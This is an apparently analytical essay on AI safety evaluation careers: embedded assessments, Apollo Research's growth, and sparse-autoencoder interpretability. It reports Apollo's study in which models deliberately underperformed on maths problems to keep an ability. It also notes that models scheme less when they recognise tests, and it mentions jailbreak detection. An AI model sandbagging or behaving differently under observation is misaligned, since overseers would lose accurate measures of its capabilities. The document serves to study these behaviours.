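A month later, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and the pilot's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, which focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

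Critics said that OpenAI had promised more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also carried OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work there would be narrower than METR had proposed. The objection seems right to me. Access to selected people and systems is useful, but an employee can follow up a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope.

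Dangerous-capability evaluation is not yet an established institution, and the companies control much of how it develops because they choose their evaluators and negotiate the access. In 2024 Barnes told Filan that METR had helped companies practise third-party evaluation but had not joined any official programme with power over releases. The 2026 agreements add access and publication rights. One of Anthropic's stated conditions is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR takes no money from the major AI companies, although The Indian Express reported that it accepts free computing credits from them.

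Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, far more than a nonprofit's budget. That could create many more lead posts than METR's own growth does, but a large consulting firm can fill them with experienced managers and specialists from other fields who have spent little time in the subfield.

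METR's embedded teams may also create lead positions. The six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work. A senior researcher outside the team therefore cannot supervise it closely, so it probably needs its own lead. That person has to judge a company's most capable models with little help from colleagues, which makes the job a poor fit for someone in their first year of alignment research.

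## Apollo Research and the argument over inexperienced founders

In May 2023, while still writing a doctoral thesis in machine learning, Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception. He had by then done alignment research for little more than a year, some of it under Beth Barnes. That September, he argued that the field needed many more organisations and that fairly junior researchers could run them. Three years after its founding, Apollo had about 35 staff.

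### Hobbhahn's three clocks

Hobbhahn's CV lists bachelor's degrees in cognitive science and computer science and a master's in machine learning, all from the University of Tübingen in Germany. In 2020 he began a doctorate there on speeding up Bayesian machine learning, which estimates how probable each answer is instead of giving a single best guess. He chose the subject because he thought it mattered for AI safety, but by January 2022 he doubted that, as he explained in *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?* (2022).

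He continued his doctorate while doing alignment research. At AI Safety Camp in 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe, supervised by Barnes, surveyed about 1,000 American online workers on moral questions and on how society should settle moral disagreements. That July he won a grant of $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*. As a MATS fellow mentored by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, he studied deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide misaligned goals.

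| Clock | Starts | Reading when Apollo launched |
|---|---|---|
| Since first alignment work | 2022, at AI Safety Camp | A little over 1 year |
| In the subfield | About 2022, with his work on deceptive alignment | About 1 year at most |
| Research of any kind | 2020 at the latest | About 3 years |

Apollo started with a team, so Hobbhahn became a research lead when it launched, or slightly earlier if the seven students he mentored in a Berkeley programme in 2023 count. He had about three years of alignment experience when Apollo launched if it is counted from 2020, when he began his doctorate for safety reasons. On the stricter count, which starts later, he had less than half the alignment experience Barnes had when she founded ARC Evals. Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?* called him one of the field's leaders when he was 27.

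He did have some practice at managing people. He had supervised four bachelor's and master's theses and led a team of 12 that organised a doctoral symposium for 100 participants.

The clocks of Apollo's other starting members are harder to work out because fewer dates are public. In its mid-2023 funding application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo wrote that all six of its technical staff had done relevant alignment research and that several had supervised others. Lee Sharkey, who led research strategy, had already published work on interpretability. The chief operating officer, Chris Akin, came from outside the field, but had more than 15 years' experience of growing start-ups and had expanded teams to over 75 people. So the team was more experienced than its chief executive's first clock suggests, particularly at running an organisation.

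### Testing for deception

A model that is good at deception could pass a test designed to detect it. Apollo therefore planned two lines of research, which Hobbhahn, Beren Millidge and colleagues (2023) described in *Announcing Apollo Research*.

In behavioural evaluations, researchers would divide deception into the abilities it requires and test each one. To deceive, a model needs to have a goal, work out which intermediate steps would serve it, and know enough about its own situation to recognise when someone is checking. Testing these abilities separately is safer than trying to produce a fully deceptive model. Apollo compared this approach to finding that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but can't build one.

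The other line was interpretability, which might reveal deception that a model's behaviour doesn't. Apollo thought existing methods were not yet good enough for the most capable models, so it began with basic research and hoped to combine the two lines later. ARC Evals was testing a wider range of abilities, mostly by observing how models behaved. Apollo's agenda was narrower, and a small new group could work on it without repeating ARC Evals' work.

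Other members of the starting team also led research. According to Apollo's 2023 hiring post, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer led the evaluations work with advice from Hobbhahn, and Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun led the interpretability work with advice from Sharkey. A new organisation with two lines of research can therefore give several people practice at leading, even if only one is chief executive.

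Apollo's first widely cited result was a demonstration for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It showed that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive the person it was working for. *The First Year Of Apollo Research* (Apollo Research, 2024) lists coverage by the BBC and Bloomberg, and a mention in a speech by the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

In December 2024, Apollo published a larger result in *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming*. Apollo defines scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned goals. In one experiment, which Hobbhahn described on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researchers gave models simple maths problems in an environment where they could discover that scoring above a threshold would lead to the removal of their mathematical ability. Nobody had told the models to protect that ability, but some reasoned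 that they wanted to keep it and deliberately got enough answers wrong to stay below the threshold.

The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, credited Hobbhahn with helping to make scheming a top-tier issue through this paper, which appeared about 19 months after Apollo's launch. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tried to train models not to scheme, which reduced the behaviour substantially but didn't eliminate it. The models were also becoming better at recognising tests, and tended to scheme less when they recognised one, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

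The interpretability work was less successful. The team spent about nine months on a new framework and a method based on it, and got mostly negative results. It did publish a better way to train sparse autoencoders.

### Money, growth and a new legal form

The largest early grant was $1,535,480 in June 2023, according to *Apollo Research* by Open Philanthropy, which was one of the main charitable funders of AI safety. By then Apollo also had about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others. Hubinger and another donor, Tristan Hume, added $300,000 through Manifund, a site where donors publicly explain their grants. Hubinger disclosed that he had mentored Hobbhahn and said his confidence in him was one reason for the grant. A trusted mentor's endorsement evidently helps newcomers with funders as well as employers.

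Apollo thought it could usefully spend $5 million to $7 million in its first year but had raised less than half of that. Redwood Research had started with $10 million and received another $10 million a year later. Apollo budgeted about $200,000 a year for each employee, including computing and office costs. It reported that a software engineer at Anthropic's London office earned £250,000 to £420,000 before equity.

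Several donors, including Hubinger, worried that Apollo would grow too fast. Apollo replied that it could always pause hiring, and forecast a staff of 15 to 30 by June 2024 if it had the money. In May 2024 it had 15, up from 7 about eight months earlier. By mid-2026 its team page listed 36 people, so it had grown by about 55% a year, roughly twice METR's recent rate.

Turnover also made people senior quickly. Only three of the eight starting members, Hobbhahn, Akin and Scheurer, were still on the list. So someone who joined in spring 2024 could be in roughly the longest-serving third of the staff two years later.

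Apollo began under the legal umbrella of a charity, Rethink Priorities. In January 2026 it announced in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors' money and has a stated public purpose. It had raised a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y and had bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer (Apollo Research, 2026). It reserved the third and sixth board seats for independent directors who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, so it had one such director.

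By May, three years after Apollo entered a new subfield, its research priorities had changed too. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo ranked evaluations second, behind research on how and why scheming arises. It was also selling Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents and blocks undesirable actions.

### The case for more organisations

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) accepted that most people should normally join an existing organisation and learn there. He thought AI safety was an exception because existing organisations were turning away so many people who could do useful work. He considered independent research a poor alternative, since few people with families or established careers would risk it.

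Hobbhahn estimated that there was 2 to 20 times as much usable talent as there were places available. The lower figure covers people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting a job, and the upper figure covers those who would need up to six months and decent mentorship. He wrote that he had no solid methodology and relied on impressions from Apollo's hiring round and from rejections by MATS and other employers. He also called the post "certainly biased", because he had just founded an organisation of the kind he was recommending.

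Such impressions can easily exaggerate the surplus. Suppose the same 100 people apply to five organisations, each with 10 places. Every organisation has ten applicants per place, but with 50 places in total, there are only two people per place. Hobbhahn did not say whether he had allowed for this. The upper figure also depends on mentors, whom employers say they lack. It is better evidence of how many people could become useful than of how many could start work if someone paid their salaries.

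One reader asked why salaries were so high if talent was plentiful. Salaries were probably high because frontier labs were bidding for the few experienced researchers.

Hobbhahn also argued that alignment needed far more people. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked on it full-time, compared with 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and 400,000 on the Apollo programme. If alignment were about as hard as those projects, the field would need to grow roughly a thousandfold. He expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier, so he wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. He doubted that existing organisations could manage that alone.

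The comparison with two huge engineering projects is loose, since nobody knows whether alignment could use 100,000 people. The field has also grown far more slowly than those projects did. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risks in 2018 and about 600 by 2025, which is growth of about 29% a year.

To start more organisations, Hobbhahn proposed that groups of two to five people work together for six months and then either continue or disband. Funders could offer a standard package of perhaps $250,000 to $500,000 for five people. He thought that even if more than half of the new organisations failed, little would be lost, because most of their staff would otherwise not have worked in the field and could take their new skills elsewhere.

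### The objections

A common objection was that the field lacked good agendas and people able to lead them, not organisations. Hobbhahn replied that people can learn research leadership on the job. He knew many people who had never led research but whom he would trust to lead an agenda for 3 to 10 people. A new group could also spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work, and develop its own ideas later.

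Apollo is only a partial test of this. It had a concrete agenda from the start, and told donors it was short of people to run experiments, not of ideas. But its leaders had to learn on the job. In their first-year review, they wrote that they had tried their new interpretability method on large models before they were sure of it on small ones. They had also tried to show the whole process by which training could make a model deceptive, and later narrowed the project to a much smaller question.

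At Apollo's rates, having four people spend nine months on an overly ambitious project costs about $600,000. Experienced leads make such mistakes too, and Apollo recognised and corrected its own within a year, so the episode supports Hobbhahn's claim that people can learn to lead. It gives less support to the idea that letting them try costs almost nothing.

Others thought the main constraint was a shortage of mentors. Hobbhahn answered that every mentor was once a junior, that some fairly junior people would already be good mentors, and that many of the best potential mentors worked at large companies where they had little reason to take on newcomers. He argued that new organisations would give more people the chance to mentor. Within Apollo's first year, Sharkey had supervised several papers by MATS fellows, including an early one on sparse autoencoders. But Apollo had no official advisers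 of its own for its first nine months, which its leaders later called a mistake.

Some people argued that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work, so the rest hardly matter. Hobbhahn's best reply was that nobody can reliably identify those few in advance. He added that they achieve more with a team around them, and that the same argument would justify stopping the field's growth at any size, whether 500 people or a million. This last point is a good reason not to treat the current size as ideal, but it doesn't show that the next hundred people would be worth the supervision they need.

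The most serious worry was that new organisations might speed up AI development. Hobbhahn himself gave the example of OpenAI, which received a large grant from Open Philanthropy and then became a leading developer of advanced AI. He thought small organisations were unlikely to do the same, since one with less than about $50 million couldn't train models close to the frontier, and funders could choose founders with a record of caring about safety.

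The $50 million threshold addresses only one way of speeding up AI. A small group can also publish an insight that helps a large company. Apollo took that risk seriously enough to keep its interpretability work private for six months, but found that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than expected. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post preferred putting new teams under existing organisations, which could control sensitive information and stop one group from acting recklessly on its own. That would reduce the risk, but it would leave new teams dependent on the organisations that Hobbhahn thought were growing too slowly.

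### A funder's view

Ajeya Cotra, who then led technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy and later joined METR, gave the most informative reply. She wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that readers who started an organisation should not expect to raise money from it easily. She was the only person there who worked mainly on technical grants, and existing commitments took up much of her time.

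Cotra also set a higher bar for founders. In her experience, seed funding for new organisations often led to complications that grants for academic research or career changes did not, particularly when the founders were younger and less experienced. Open Philanthropy might therefore pay for someone's doctorate but decline to fund the same person's organisation. She was very uncertain about this policy and said she might change it after more thought. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, likewise expected to favour independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations.

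The main weakness in Hobbhahn's claim that little is lost when a new organisation fails is that he counted the staff's lost work, which may be small, but not the time of the few people who could judge whether a proposal was any good. If a grantmaker needs two weeks to assess and monitor a young organisation, twenty of them take most of a working year. The standard package he proposed would reduce that time, but each organisation would receive less scrutiny.

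### A doctorate first

People who want to lead research could instead train for longer before they start. In a good doctorate, an experienced adviser can often say within a week whether an idea is promising, while someone working alone may need six months of experiments to find out. Doctoral students have several years of funding and much freedom to choose their own questions. They also learn habits that self-taught researchers often miss, such as comparing a result with a simple baseline and repeating an experiment to see how much the outcome varies. Researchers at a company get less practice at choosing questions, and those at a small non-profit may have managers who are quite junior.

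A doctorate has considerable drawbacks. It may teach someone to predict whether an experiment will work without teaching them to judge whether the result matters for safety. Advisers vary widely, and many students suffer from poor mental health. Someone who started a five-year doctorate in September 2023 would finish in 2028, whereas Apollo went from its launch to testing OpenAI's o1 model before release in under two years. How much the time matters depends on when one expects highly capable AI. Even someone who expects it soon might benefit from a doctorate if the training made their later research several times better.

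Hobbhahn took both routes, though people sometimes treat them as alternatives. He had almost completed a doctorate when he founded Apollo, and he had used the freedom of the doctorate to do alignment work largely unrelated to his thesis. His career is evidence that someone can found an organisation soon after entering alignment, but not that they can skip research training. His training fits the 80,000 Hours finding that most research leads have a PhD.

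### What followed

Hobbhahn named two lines of work by junior researchers that he would have given at least $500,000 each. One applied singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. Open Philanthropy later recommended $1,557,000 for Timaeus, an organisation that develops the theory. The other line of work sought ways to identify what a model internally represents as true. Cadenza Labs, the group behind it, had formed during MATS and commented on the post that it was still looking for money. Another commenter, who had worked full-time on interpretability for four months, wanted to start a laboratory but had applied to incubators and venture funds without success.

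Redwood Research had planned to grow fairly quickly but then scaled down, and critics were questioning its record when Hobbhahn wrote. He defended it as mostly a success because it had trained many capable researchers. Its staff went on to start the subfield of AI control, so a funder who judged Redwood by its headcount in 2023 would have badly underestimated it.

Large companies can't guarantee a team's survival either. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which announced in 2023 that it would build an automated alignment researcher, later collapsed, and its co-lead Jan Leike now heads alignment science at Anthropic. This supports Hobbhahn's point that people from a failed project can continue elsewhere, though that is much easier for a well-known lead than for a junior contributor.

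The September 2025 count found 68 active technical organisations, and its fitted growth rate of 24% a year implies that there were about 44 when Hobbhahn wrote. But the count leaves out organisations that had closed, so it can't show how many failed. A group of three that disbands after six months may leave no public trace except a grant application. The count also doesn't track the size of organisations over time, so it can't show whether new ones added more people than old ones did.

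Hobbhahn was right that someone with about a year in alignment could build a useful organisation, and Apollo produced results in less time than a new doctoral student would have needed to finish a thesis. His view that new organisations would relieve the shortage of mentors has less support. Two years later, after perhaps two dozen more organisations had been founded, employers were still telling MATS that they had too few people who could supervise.

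## Sparse autoencoders and the leaders of interpretability teams

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the main project of several interpretability teams in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team had mostly turned to other methods. By then, some of the people who had developed SAEs or led teams that used them had been research leads for at least two years. Their later careers show whether a lead role depends on the technique that was popular when someone got it.

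### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Each number comes from one neuron, and the numbers are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few features are active at once.

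An activation is then a weighted sum of features. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* gives the example of a model that writes "prince" because its activations add up to 2 parts "royal", 0.5 parts "male" and 3 parts "young". Researchers see only the total and have to work out both the features and the weights.

An SAE is a small network that learns to do this. Its encoder turns an activation into a longer list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, training minimises the loss

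L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x is the original activation, x̂ is the rebuilt one and c is the list of feature strengths. The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the two activations. The term ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the strengths, and α sets how heavily it counts. Without this sparsity penalty, the SAE could rebuild every activation from a large number of features that meant nothing individually.

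Suppose an activation has two numbers, x = (1.2, 1.6), and an SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder measures how far the activation points in each direction, which gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. It then adds a learned offset for each feature, here −1.7, −1.7 and −0.05, and replaces negative results with zero. The resulting feature strengths are 0, 0 and 1.95, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as (1.17, 1.56). With α = 0.1, the reconstruction error is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.195, for a loss of 0.1975.

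The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) could rebuild the activation perfectly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, but the penalty would be 0.28. Training therefore favours the answer with one active feature, even though its reconstruction is slightly too small. If α were 4 or above, switching every feature off would give the lowest loss for this activation.

### Small enough for a few people

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, in the months after Anthropic published a paper on superposition in September 2022. They started with artificial data, as they described in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made up twice as many features as there were dimensions, mixed a few at a time to produce fake activations, and checked whether an SAE could recover the original features.

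The SAE recovered the features that the researchers had built into the artificial data, which slightly surprised them. But low reconstruction error did not prove that an SAE had found the right features, because one with too weak a penalty reconstructed the data well from the wrong ones. The researchers could tell only because they had chosen the right features themselves. Nobody knows the right features for a real language model, and their first results on a small one looked so different from those on artificial data that they called for more experiments. They published the unfinished work so that others could build on it. *Replication* reproduced the artificial-data result and released code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. It also mentions other replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

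In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs, who contributed equally, worked with Robert Huben and Sharkey to apply SAEs to real models. They mainly studied two openly available language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and training an SAE took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. Cunningham had support from MATS, Riggs from the Long-Term Future Fund and Huben from Open Philanthropy. OpenAI gave the group credits for the larger models the researchers used to describe features.

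To score a feature, GPT-4 read passages in which the feature was active and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would activate in other passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. The first five features in one layer scored from −0.11, for one described as "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for one that responded mainly to the number 5. On average, SAE features scored far higher than features from other methods in the early layers, but barely higher in the last layer.

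The group also tested what features did. Removing one that responded to apostrophes made the model less likely to predict the "s" that often follows. But the SAEs missed a lot. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the smaller model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, from 25 to 40.

Anthropic published its own results on 4 October 2023. Its paper had 24 authors but also studied a tiny model, with one layer and 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features and examined one with 4,096 in detail. They used 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham's group used, and found that more data made the features sharper. Sharkey's and Cunningham's groups, made up of a few people on grants, had kept pace with Anthropic, and the paper acknowledged their work as independent investigations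 of the same approach.

Small groups could match the leading result for only about eight months. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. People outside the company had no access to the model's activations, though small groups could still work on open models and build tools.

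### Neel Nanda's route to a team

Nanda graduated in pure mathematics from Cambridge in 2020 and has no graduate degree. He writes in *About Me* that he had interned at trading firms but decided against finance, and spent the next year interning at the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He then worked on language-model interpretability at Anthropic under Chris Olah, whose earlier research on image models had drawn Nanda to the subject.

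After leaving Anthropic, he worked independently. In one project, he studied a small model that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and found that it used an unexpected algorithm based on Fourier transforms. When he gave an interview to Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2023) in early February 2023, he was about to join DeepMind's language-model interpretability team.

Nanda expected to be an individual researcher, but a few months later the team's lead stepped down and he gradually took over. He told 80,000 Hours that this happened "by accident", and that he didn't know whether he would be good at the job but accepted because the downside seemed low. By July 2025 he was leading about eight people.

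| Clock | Starts | Reading when Nanda took over, probably in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Since first alignment work | 2020, with his internships | About 3 years |
| In the subfield (mechanistic interpretability) | About 2021, at Anthropic | About 2 years |
| Research of any kind | 2020 | About 3 years |

Podcast introductions credit him with about four years in interpretability as of mid-2025, but he had about half that when he became lead. He had almost no experience with SAEs at that point, because he joined DeepMind before either of the main 2023 papers appeared, and his predecessor probably stepped down before then too. Experience with SAEs therefore doesn't explain how he got the post, though his team soon made them its focus. An early progress update from Google DeepMind listed the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them.

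The field's youth partly explains Nanda's rise. 80,000 Hours host Rob Wiblin, introducing the first of two interviews with him, estimated that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years. If it grew from 5 people to 160, for example, it doubled every year, and someone with two years' experience was in the most experienced quarter. It was therefore not unusual for a lead to have so little experience, but many other people had as much.

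Growth doesn't explain why the job was open or why the team chose him. He had been there only a few months, so someone else would have gotten the job under strict seniority.

His public work probably helped. According to Wiblin, he once published a blog post every day for a month to overcome perfectionism, and later posted unedited three-hour videos of himself reading through well-known papers, including one video that drew 30,000 views. He also wrote a glossary of the field and created TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models' internals. Such work lets an employer see how someone thinks about research before hiring them. He had also taught many newcomers the subject through this work.

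Nanda had no management experience, but he had supervised research. MATS's *Wes Gurnee* shows that Gurnee worked under him in the winter 2022–23 cohort, around the time Nanda moved to DeepMind. If Nanda directed a second person's work that winter, he was already a research lead when the vacancy arose. He has now mentored about 50 people, but most of them came later, so the total is better evidence of his influence since then than of how he got the job. By mid-2025, seven of them worked at frontier AI companies.

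In an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Nanda joked that the most important factor was not spending five years on a PhD. But he also said that doctoral students are often freer than industry researchers to pursue new agendas, and that the field needs more people who can lead such agendas. Instead of a doctorate, he had a job under one of the subfield's founders when very few such jobs existed.

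### Authors and tool builders

Writing an early paper did not necessarily lead to running a team. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues has more than 1,000 citations, as Newman's model of first-mover advantage would predict for one of the first papers on a fast-growing topic. By May 2024, Cunningham was working at Anthropic and had co-written its study of Claude 3 Sonnet with 25 others. Riggs continued to work on SAEs and, under the name Logan Smith, co-wrote *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* with eight others. In their publicly known later work, both have done research of this kind rather than led a team.

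Sharkey did become a lead, but before the paper came out. He was in charge of research strategy at Apollo when it launched in May 2023. He had co-written a 2021 paper on AI agents that pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar settings, so by then he had worked on alignment for at least two years, but on SAEs for less than one. As a founder, he also didn't need anyone to promote him.

Joseph Bloom's career depended more on SAEs. He studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne, trained at a programme for alignment engineers and then did independent research on a type of model that learns to act in games. His Manifund profile describes him as an independently funded engineer and one of two maintainers of TransformerLens, which Nanda created. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, Nanda then mentored him in the fifth MATS cohort, in the winter of 2023–24.

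Bloom wrote SAELens, a software package for training and studying SAEs, and co-founded Decode Research, a nonprofit that builds tools for other researchers. He also mentored a project on feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature such as "begins with A" fails to respond to some words because a more specific feature has taken its place. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed him at Decode in January 2025. By April, he was running the White Box Evaluations Team at the UK's AI Security Institute, where "white box" means evaluators can look inside the model.

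Jack Lindsey rose within Anthropic, a frontier lab, and led a team there by late 2025. He did not co-write the lab's October 2023 paper, but by spring 2024 he was listed as first author on its research into how SAE training should scale with computing power. He was new to alignment when he joined, but had research experience from his doctorate in neuroscience.

| First known lead role | Since first alignment work | Working on SAEs | Research of any kind |
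|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, at Apollo by May 2023 | At least 2 years | Under 1 year | At least 2 years |
| Bloom, at the AI Security Institute by April 2025 | About 2 years | A little over 1 year | At least 2 years |
| Lindsey, at Anthropic by late 2025 | About 2 years | About 2 years | Much longer, including a doctorate |

These figures are approximate, and Bloom's would be lower if his mentoring in 2024 counts as his first lead role. They are close to Nanda's, although Bloom and Lindsey reached their posts about two years after he did.

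Anthropic's hiring shows how favourable the conditions were. In spring 2024, Anthropic (2024) reported that its interpretability team had 17 people, 10 of them hired in 2023. If nobody had left, the team had at most seven people at the start of 2023 and grew at least 2.4-fold that year. A large share of Lindsey's colleagues were therefore also new when he joined. Anthropic expected to keep expanding the team substantially into 2025.

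This growth also drew people out of PhD programs. Bricken paused a PhD at Harvard and became the first-listed author of Anthropic's 2023 paper. Nanda persuaded Josh Engels, who had already done strong interpretability research, to leave his PhD a few years early and join the DeepMind team. Wiblin quotes Nanda's view that the point of a PhD is to get a good research job, so someone who gets such a job can consider the PhD finished. Gurnee, by contrast, completed his PhD at MIT before joining Anthropic.

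### Goodfire's experienced founders

Interpretability has also produced companies. Goodfire, which started in San Francisco in 2024, raised $50 million the following year. It has worked on several kinds of model. Its *Painting With Concepts*, for example, examines the layer of an image generator that determines a picture's main elements.

Goodfire was a new company in a new subfield, but its founders had substantial records. Eric Ho, its chief executive, had co-founded the recruiting company RippleMatch, where Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, had been an early engineer. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, had spent years on interpretability at Google DeepMind, including research on how AlphaZero represents chess. Ho and Balsam would rate low on experience in alignment research and high on experience building a company, while McGrath was a veteran by the subfield's standards.

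Apollo also started with a mix of business and research experience, but at Goodfire the chief executive had the business experience. Investors may prefer that, because they need both good research and a product that sells. Goodfire has also recruited experienced scientists, including at least one former Harvard postdoctoral researcher. Its existence is therefore good evidence that the subfield created senior jobs, though it does little to show that newcomers got them.

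Bloom was closer to being a newcomer when he co-founded Decode Research, within about two years of starting alignment work. It made tools that other researchers could use for free. The founder of such an organisation can show its value with working software, without first persuading investors that there is a market.

### The results of March 2025

By early 2025, researchers had trained many SAEs but had no agreed way to tell whether they were useful. Nanda's team had mostly tried to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. An SAE with a better trade-off did not necessarily reveal more about what a model was doing.

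Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore chose a practical task and published the results in March 2025. They wanted to use a model's activations to detect harmful requests, even those containing jailbreaks, which are text designed to get past the model's refusals. The model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's openly available Gemma 2.

They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and used jailbreaks absent from the training examples. This set also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking for synonyms of the important words in a harmful prompt.

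The baseline was a linear probe, a much older and simpler method. A probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and researchers fit the weights to examples labelled harmful or harmless. The team expected a probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought a classifier built from a few SAE features would do better on new jailbreaks because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

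They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and over 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features fit the training data but were distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

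The team then checked whether the SAEs were losing information by training linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. AUROC fell by only about 0.002 on ordinary test examples, but by 0.048 on the new jailbreaks, or 0.039 with the SAEs that had received further training. The SAEs had failed to rebuild some information that helped the ordinary probe recognise unfamiliar attacks.

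SAEs also helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other clues, which also stopped the linear probe from relying on them. This makes the comparison with the probe slightly unfair to SAEs, although other researchers found such flaws with simpler methods.

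A result on one task does not settle how useful SAEs are, and Smith and colleagues gave several possible explanations for it. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. Or the SAEs may have missed the relevant features, which better training might fix. The team could not tell which explanation was right, and was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a probe on new kinds of prompt.

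Other studies had similar results. Subhash Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE classifiers with simpler ones across many datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs had no consistent advantage under difficult conditions. This evidence is not fully independent, because Kantamneni and Engels did the work in Nanda's MATS stream, with Nanda as a co-author. But a team at Apollo found that linear probes beat SAEs at detecting deception, and other groups had poor results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Researchers at Anthropic, however, found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse.

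The DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, but did not call SAEs useless. Some of the best evidence for them comes from a different kind of task. In an experiment led by Sam Marks at Anthropic, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with an SAE won so quickly that its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. Researchers can use an SAE to get ideas about what to look for when they don't already know, whereas a probe requires labelled examples of something they already have in mind.

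### Pragmatic interpretability

At the start of December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It would move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe. Researchers would pick a goal, find a task on current models that measured progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. In more open-ended exploration, they would aim for promising results within two weeks and otherwise try another approach.

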